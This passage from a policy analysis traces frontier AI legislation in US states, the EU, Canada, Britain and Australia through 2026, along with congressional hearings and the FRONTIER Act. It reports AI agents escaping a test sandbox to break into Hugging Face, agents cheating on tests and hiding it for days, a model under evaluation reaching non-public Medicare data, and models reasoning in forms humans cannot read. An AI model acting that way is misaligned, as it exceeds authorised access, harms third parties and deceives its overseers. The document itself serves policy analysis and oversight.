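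That vote does not prove that the milder framing worked. The Daily Herald also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which imposed much lighter duties on them than SB 1047 would have. The strictness of the duties, the industry's position and the sponsors' language all changed between 2024 and 2026, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. Strictness seems the best explanation, because the governors of California and New York both accepted that the danger was real but approved a law only without the bar on release. Legislatures also passed laws devoted to dangers that the official state AI reports of the same period barely covered.

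### The patchwork dispute

Opponents of SB 1047 also argued that a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" would fracture the national market. The industry associations pointed out in April 2024 that President Biden's executive order already covered large models and that federal standards were on the way. That objection was reasonable at the time, but it became much weaker when President Trump revoked the order nine months later.

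The states responded by copying one another's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three laws and notes that Illinois barred its cities and counties from regulating AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers said the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

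Other lawyers still call the growing set of state laws a patchwork, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) do in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers face three agencies, two registration schedules and different deadlines, but these duties do not appear to conflict. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and one framework can serve all three states. For firms with more than $500 million in revenue, the extra cost is probably small.

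Both newer laws also allow federal rules to substitute for state requirements. New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its law only if the substitute also requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could override both laws with a preemption clause, but the Senate removed a proposed broad moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025.

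The patchwork objection would be much stronger against state licensing. A developer subject to three states' disclosure laws has to prepare three sets of similar documents, but licensing agencies in those states could reach opposite decisions about the same model. If California refused a licence to train, a company based there would have to move the work or abandon it, and customers in every other state might lose the model too. The states therefore managed to match their laws partly because they chose rules that let developers decide whether to release a model.

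## Parliaments outside the United States, 2023 to 2026

The European Union, like the American states, let developers decide whether to release a model, but it set far larger fines for breaking its rules. Canada's bill died in January 2025, and Britain and Australia were still debating binding rules in late 2026.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft sorted AI systems by use and barely covered general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models that other products run on. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register each model in an EU database.

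The member governments also had to agree, and that November France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lie in how people use AI and not in the technology itself, much as IBM's Christina Montgomery had told the US Senate. Competition was a large part of their motive, at least as much with American companies as with Chinese ones. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young developers that their governments hoped would catch up.

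Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on promises, and the two sides reached a deal in December. The final text has binding duties, but developers can show that they meet them by following a code of practice, so part of the three governments' idea survived. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron of France complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

No EU institution had proposed a licence for these models. The dispute was over whether developers should have any enforceable duties. The Act also follows European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer usually declares that its product meets the requirements and officials check afterwards. A developer must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. It must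 also evaluate the model, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, if necessary with access to the source code. It can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million, compared with $3 million in New York or Illinois. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

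Europe does not require preapproval of general-purpose models, although Senator Schatz said in May 2025 that nobody on his side wanted European-style preapproval. The European Commission's power to order a recall is closer to emergency suspension, and it also depends on an official acting in time.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks. A minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, offered amendments that listed high-impact uses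 and added duties for general-purpose systems.

Bengio, who had asked US senators the previous July to require licences for AI, told the House of Commons industry committee in February 2024 to pass a law quickly, even if it was imperfect, because superhuman AI might be only a few years away. He wanted the government to start at once with a register of systems above a certain level of capability, because a register was the quickest measure to set up. He also wanted developers to bear the cost of showing that their systems were safe.

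Many other witnesses criticized the bill for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Academics and civil society groups complained that the government had consulted too few people, and that one minister would both promote the AI industry and regulate it. Several wanted the committee to remove the AI part of the bill and start again. Large American technology companies made a mild version of the competition argument, asking for narrower definitions and for rules consistent with those of other countries. Their changes would have made the bill less strict.

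The bill died before the committee reached its AI clauses, so none of this decided the outcome. The Liberals had no majority in the House, and opposition members could outvote them on the committee. Members took the privacy clauses first and got stuck on a proposed privacy tribunal. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau then ended the parliamentary session when he announced his resignation on 6 January 2025, which killed the bill. That June Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", but this change of tone came five months after the bill's death and cannot have caused it.

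### British evidence on superintelligence and prior approval

British legislators have discussed superintelligence more directly than US senators did in 2023. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on developing it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who called the debate, recommended the approach of the Warnock inquiry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). That 1980s inquiry led to a law under which a regulator licenses embryo research. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said in the debate that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years.

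The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws up to six members from each House, also took evidence on AI. In its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript from that December, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville called for a ban on uncontrolled general superintelligence. Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative, asked how anyone could stop its development. Yampolskiy replied that no single tool would be enough. He suggested appealing to company leaders' self-interest, banning the work wherever a government has control, and looking at training data, since a general system needs data of every kind while a biology tool may need only DNA. He accepted much of the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence and conceded that these measures would at best delay the problem. He still wanted a ban because he thought the delay was worthwhile.

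Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school was more sceptical about superintelligence and wanted a public body that follows the newest models closely and responds quickly as harms appear. He said the people behind ChatGPT had no idea it would disrupt education. His approach suits such surprises, which schools can recover from. It would do little against the danger Yampolskiy described, which Mollick said he was not dismissing.

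Three regulators then told the committee that they could not refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance, Computer Weekly reported. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Three weeks later she put the comparison to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan answered that AI is not medicine and is "much more similar to, say, the internet". He said existing law mostly checks compliance after release, while the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models beforehand by agreement with developers. Cruz had made the same comparison to the internet in 2025, although Blumenthal had drawn the opposite lesson from it.

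Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, raised the view that Britain cannot compete with the United States and China. Narayan called Britain's position in AI the most important question he thought about, and wanted the country to buy chips from several suppliers and build up its own companies. Neither man used Britain's competitive position as an argument against safety rules. Narayan was less convincing when Dame Chi Onwurah asked whether the government had completed a review of gaps in AI regulation, because he could describe only the gap the government had found in online safety law.

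### Two committee reports and the government's response

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and chair of the human rights committee, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support.

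The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed on 14 September. It calls for an AI bill and a single statutory regulator. It proposes banning the most dangerous uses and requiring prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights. This is a licensing requirement, but it depends on the risk to human rights rather than the compute used in training. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* also lists the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence among the proposed prohibitions.

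Most of the committee's case rests on harms that have already happened, such as deepfake sexual images and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. This makes its case easier to prove than the forecasts behind the American calls for licences, but the data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

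Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model before release and of any power to halt its deployment. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It noted that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction make most of the advanced models, but still asked for these powers. It also argued for regulation on grounds of economic competition, estimating that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trusted it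 enough to use it.

Ministers accepted much of the diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AI might advance faster than the means to control it. His statement followed a summer in which agents had escaped their tests, most notably to attack the AI company Hugging Face. He disclosed that AISI had also had an incident, which complicates the case for having government testers handle the most dangerous models. He added that no country could address the risks alone.

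The human rights committee gave the government two months to reply to the 20 recommendations in its report (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents, but no AI bill or regulator. The government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to improve near-miss reporting and protection against loss of control. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it had already rejected a kill switch, which Clement-Jones had proposed as an amendment to that bill. Narayan also said officials had been working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models for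 AISI. This supports the committees' complaint, because a regulator with a legal right of access would not have to negotiate to keep it.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He feared systems that could improve themselves without people. His main remedy was the "Manchester Compact", an agreement he hoped the G20 countries would sign in November 2027.

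10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four principles he wants countries to agree on: human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. The Associated Press contrasted his warning with President Trump's emphasis on beating China. The need for international agreement can also become a reason to postpone a law at home, but Britain could require tests of models sold there while it negotiated with other countries.

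### Australia and the Medicare portal

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models, including testing before release. It set them aside in December 2025, choosing to rely mainly on existing laws, but an incident later reopened the debate.

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation gained access to non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its training incidents, but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. It said the model had not reached any personal health records. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), which covered a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined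 to attend and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology.

The committee had 12 members from Labor, the Liberals and the independents. When asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and that it had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

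Mandatory incident reporting emerged as the remedy, and Kwon supported it because it would set "clear expectations". The government had already formed a task force and was considering further regulation. The reach of a reporting rule would depend heavily on how it defined an incident. California's law requires reporting of a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a copy of that law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. Reporting also happens after the event, so it would not have kept the agent out of the portal.

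Arguments about inevitability played little part in the reported exchanges. Competition mattered because the Labor government wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia, rather than because of the race with China. That gives ministers a reason to prefer a duty the companies already accept.

### How much a parliamentary majority changes

A British government with a majority can normally pass its bills without the opposition, and Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons in 2024. It faces no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, so Britain's lack of a frontier AI law mostly results from ministers' choices. Labour members held half the seats on the human rights committee and seven of 11 on the business committee, but they could not make the government introduce a bill.

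Canada's government would probably have passed its bill if it had held a majority. It wanted the bill and had two and a half years to pass it, but could not control the committee's timetable. Australia's Labor government has a large majority in the lower house but needs other parties' votes to pass bills in the Senate.

The European Union passed the strictest of these laws although no party held a majority in its Parliament. The Commission and most member governments wanted a law, and Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46. A majority seems to help only when the executive has already decided to legislate. None of these four executives proposed licensing frontier models, so their legislatures never voted on a government bill to require it.

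## How lawmakers described the danger in 2026

Until July 2026, members of Congress who talked about dangerous AI usually meant its use as a weapon by others. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, by Lee, describes a December 2025 House hearing on an attack in which a group backed by the Chinese Communist Party used Anthropic's model Claude to spy on about 30 American targets with little human direction. On 4 June 2026 Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked colleagues to imagine a Chinese state hacker with a model that finds software flaws "faster than any human team alive". His statement, published by EIN Presswire, also warned that an adversary could copy an American model and remove its safeguards. Fear of foreign attackers gives Congress a reason to guard models and chips closely, but less reason to restrain American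 developers, whom these lawmakers portray as victims or allies.

A few members had already described a different danger. At the June 2025 hearing on China, Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to show a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control (U.S. Congress, 2025), because he had no real case on anything like that scale.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share models and code. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

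Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of frontier models, later described the scale of the incident to senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

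Altman had wanted tests for this kind of escape in 2023. His company's agents managed one in the middle of a test.

Human decisions also contributed to the incident. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI chose the evaluation's conditions and objectives and deliberately left safeguards off. He calls the result a foreseeable failure of governance. In a September letter to Altman, Hawley similarly called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents were misbehaving, Axios reported.

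According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that several of its models had broken into companies from supposedly sealed environments, and Meta made a similar discovery. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers. That total is a poor measure of danger because it includes agents that only faked results, but it does suggest that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated.

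### Cantwell's case for federal testing

In the last week of July the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, where Maria Cantwell asked about the attack. In May 2025 she had asked witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Now she wanted federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and from experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. She criticised people who said companies should certify themselves because "we just have to go fast". She said Congress had to agree quickly on the right layers of security.

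Her witness was Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. He wanted the government to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack, test models before release so that officials learn which threats are coming, and study the separate supply chain behind each threat. He thought voluntary self-certification was far too weak for the size of the problem. He said the country does not accept "paperwork" as the response to massive safety and security concerns in any other field.

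That is an overstatement. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks afterwards. But car makers must certify to detailed federal standards, and a regulator can order a recall. Frontier developers have no federal standard to certify against, so a company's certificate would show only that it had met a standard it chose itself.

Cantwell's remedy also fits the incident less well than she implied. OpenAI was already testing its models before release, and the incident occurred during that testing. A law requiring only such tests would not have removed the danger. Government testers might contain a model better, although Britain's AISI has also had an incident. The attack better supports security rules that cover testing and internal use. The argument for government experts rests mainly on biological and nuclear risks, where officials know things that companies do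 not.

### The pauses, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

The Center for AI Safety reported that in August OpenAI paused internal use of its next flagship model, Astra, where that use did not meet new security standards. OpenAI also suspended part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

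In 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. These pauses were practical, but they were short or partial, and each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and personally estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 percent. William Saunders had given the Senate an estimate at least as alarming in 2024.

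The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had drawn, including comments from members who seldom enter debates on AI. Ted Cruz, who in 2025 had been suspicious even of voluntary guidance, called the danger "scary stuff" on television and pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks.

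On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He feared that AI would soon build its own successors without human help, and he cited Hugging Face as evidence. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Amodei also said in a television interview that he supported regulation because it "constrains the private companies", according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). The same article called the plan wishful thinking because none of the companies had given up ground to a rival.

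The essay is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry relies on a belief in inevitability. In 2023, Blumenthal told two signatories of the pause letter that no pause would happen. In 2026, the heads of the leading companies said a slowdown was necessary, but the president and the Speaker of the House resisted them.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" as head of a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

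Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, began by stressing that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". He told the senators that agents can now finish tasks that take human experts days. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that agents do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems.

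Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, which they did not fully understand. They could train another model to translate, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

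Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) explains why voluntary disclosure falls short. He left OpenAI in 2024 partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He said there had been several rogue swarms, one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, but that the company let METR investigate only one incident and gave it six days on the premises. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to look into one death while refusing questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

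Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Kokotajlo went further, citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development and suggesting a cut to, for example, 10 percent. If companies were really slowing down, he said, their progress towards automating research would visibly slow too. This is a good test because it doesn't rely on executives' promises, but the companies alone hold most of the data, so it would require the disclosure that he and Painter wanted.

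Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, and complained that executives wanted "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He argued that an AI agent is a product, and that if its maker builds it recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the maker should pay. He also opposed letting AI companies write the rules or giving them an antitrust exemption to coordinate.

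His slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. But his planned bill would make developers liable only for reckless design, which is much harder to prove. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, asked for strict liability where an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also warned that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

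Another weakness of the product comparison is that American product-liability law normally applies to companies that sell or distribute something, and OpenAI had not sold the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A keeper whose tiger escapes would be a closer analogy. Ohm thought other existing law, such as negligence, might still apply. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It sought an order against unauthorised access rather than damages, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported.

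The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being "morally bound" and urged support for the testing bill he and Hawley had introduced in 2025. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the country needed more than "empty declarations". Altman's vague answer in May 2025 about OpenAI's promises to the Biden White House gave their doubts some support.

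Several senators again raised competition with China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt torn between the danger and the competition. Gallego doubted that China would press ahead without restraint, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. He was right that Beijing has its own reasons to control agents, but it could do so without slowing its developers.

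### Old words for a new case

Most of the words lawmakers used to describe the danger in 2026 were already in use in 2023, but lawmakers could now apply them to an actual event, and more of them did.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a kill-switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu wrote in his office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that if a human had done what the agents did, "it would be a felony". Ro Khanna, also a California Democrat, wanted an agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress. Outside Congress, two experts, identified by Common Dreams as Arnold and Llerena, compared the breach to a plane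 crash and wanted a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel testimony.

| Description | In 2023 | In 2026 | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | Marcus's review and recalls | Hawley | Lawsuits, recalls |
| Rogue agent | Bengio, as a forecast | The title of Hawley's hearing | Monitoring, containment, outside evaluation |
| Machine that needs a kill switch | Russell | Lieu, Moran and Khanna | Emergency shutdown |
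| Reactor or aircraft | Graham; Smith of Microsoft | Khanna | An agency that can refuse approval |
| Crash to investigate | Not prominent | Arnold and Llerena | Incident reporting, compulsory investigation |
| Crime | Not prominent | Lieu and Hawley | Prosecution |
| National emergency | Not prominent | Luna | Rapid legislation |

Only the comparison with reactors and aircraft leads naturally to a licence, and the reported recommendations of the five witnesses at Hawley's hearing did not include one. This is surprising because Bengio had used the danger of losing control to argue for licences, and the evidence for that danger was far better in 2026. One possible reason is that an accident directs attention to blame and repair, whereas a forecast has no victim to compensate, so only prevention is left to discuss. Another is political caution, which was already visible in 2025.

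The word "rogue" also affects who gets the blame. It suggests an employee who ignored instructions, which shifts blame away from the employer. Hawley used the word repeatedly but countered that implication by calling the agents products. Branch avoided it by focusing on OpenAI's decisions.

A kill switch would have helped only if it came with constant monitoring and a duty to shut the system down when something went wrong. The agents went undetected for days, and Hawley complained that OpenAI's staff did too little once they knew.

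### Doubts about the alarm

WLRN reported that Trump dismissed as a "hoax" the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Durbin had raised a similar question in 2023. If strict rules would ruin the companies, they seem sincere in asking for them. A more suspicious explanation is that they expect mild rules, or rules that hurt their rivals more. The Wall Street Journal found some support for the suspicious explanation, reporting that companies that publicly welcomed oversight had sometimes privately warned against steps they considered too burdensome.

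Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that campaign on extinction risk. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Coordination would not be evidence that he was right or wrong.

Hugging Face reported the incident and outside researchers examined it, so it was not a hoax. But it is weak evidence of extinction risk, because agents with their safeguards off cheated on a test and broke into a company, and nobody died. Someone can accept every detail of METR's account and still think Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is far too high.

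Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told the September hearing that an AI system had guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had taken the ordinary precaution of changing its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was making attacks faster and easier rather than creating new kinds, but said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks.

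House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. His objection to haste deserves more weight than his point about China, because members still disagreed about what to regulate, and a law written in a panic might have covered little beyond the last accident. But lawmakers can give "not in a rush" as a reason every year, and more than three years had passed since Altman first asked the Senate for licensing.

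Other members cared more about harms that people already suffer. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, questioned Hawley's witnesses about AI fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. An opinion article on Common Dreams expressed sympathy for a proposed ban on superintelligence but called on Congress to also limit what agents may do in the real world, arguing that such limits were more immediate and easier to enforce. Such limits would have applied directly to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

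### What moved legislators

The dates help somewhat to separate the effects of incidents, insiders and public opinion. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already proposed testing by the National Security Agency when OpenAI made its disclosure. The kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act followed two days after the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act is too detailed to have been drafted in two days, so its sponsors must have begun earlier. The attack may have affected when they introduced the bill and how much attention it got.

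Insiders' warnings had little visible effect on their own. Four insiders testified in September 2024, but Congress passed no legislation in response. The attack alone prompted bills and letters within weeks, many of them from members who already worked on AI. Concern spread much further after Coxon's resignation, and the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* described the backlash as reaching a new high that week. This pattern suggests that the attack made Coxon's warning believable and that the warning helped members see what the attack might mean. Hawley's letter to Altman cited both the attack and the warning.

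But too much else changed at the same time. OpenAI and METR had published detailed findings on the attack two weeks before Coxon quit, Congress was returning from its summer recess, and an election was less than two months away. One policy adviser told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Researchers had been testifying to Congress since 2023, though most members do not sit on the committees that heard them.

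Public opinion is the hardest of the three to assess. Coxon's posts spread rapidly on X, but that is a poor guide to what voters in Iowa or Florida think. Members may also have been anticipating voters' anger rather than responding to it.

To get better evidence, a researcher could start by dating each member's first public call for a binding rule. If most came between 21 July and 7 September, the incident mattered most, and if they cluster in the following week, Coxon mattered most. Congressional offices log calls and letters, so the researcher could also check whether members called for a rule before or after their constituents contacted them. Dated drafts of the bills would show which clauses sponsors added after the attack. An experiment could randomly assign state legislators to receive an account of the attack, an insider's warning or a poll of their own voters, then ask which remedies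 they would support.

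## The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft law on frontier models, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would have had the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license private assessors of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan and their own announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Obernolte introduced it in June, probably confusing it with the draft.

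In that announcement, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape of OpenAI's system that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said researchers, experts and civil society groups had helped improve the first draft. None of the sponsors mentioned a hearing or a witness, so the announcement does not connect any clause to testimony.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The U.S. House bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill counts any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whereas New York and Illinois count the theft of weights only if someone is hurt. Under the federal bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

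Large developers would also have to register every year and name their main owners. They could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file, and the fine for doing so would be $10,000 a day. As in Illinois, no official would judge whether the model was safe. These developers would also send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

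The very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

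This is a cost-benefit test, and it could permit a lot of danger. A model that would probably bring $200 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $50 billion. In 2023 Stuart Russell told the Senate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion. An assessor who accepted that figure could approve almost any risk short of extinction. The Act also does not specify whose benefits count, although the company's customers might gain while other people bore the risk. Under the Romney group's 2024 bill, the question was how much a model increased danger over what a person could do without it, which is easier to test.

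The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. A developer that failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the Act does not expressly require the developer to carry out the fixes. The Under Secretary's regulations might, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

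The first compulsory report from these assessments might arrive two years or more after enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed.

### The Secretary's emergency power

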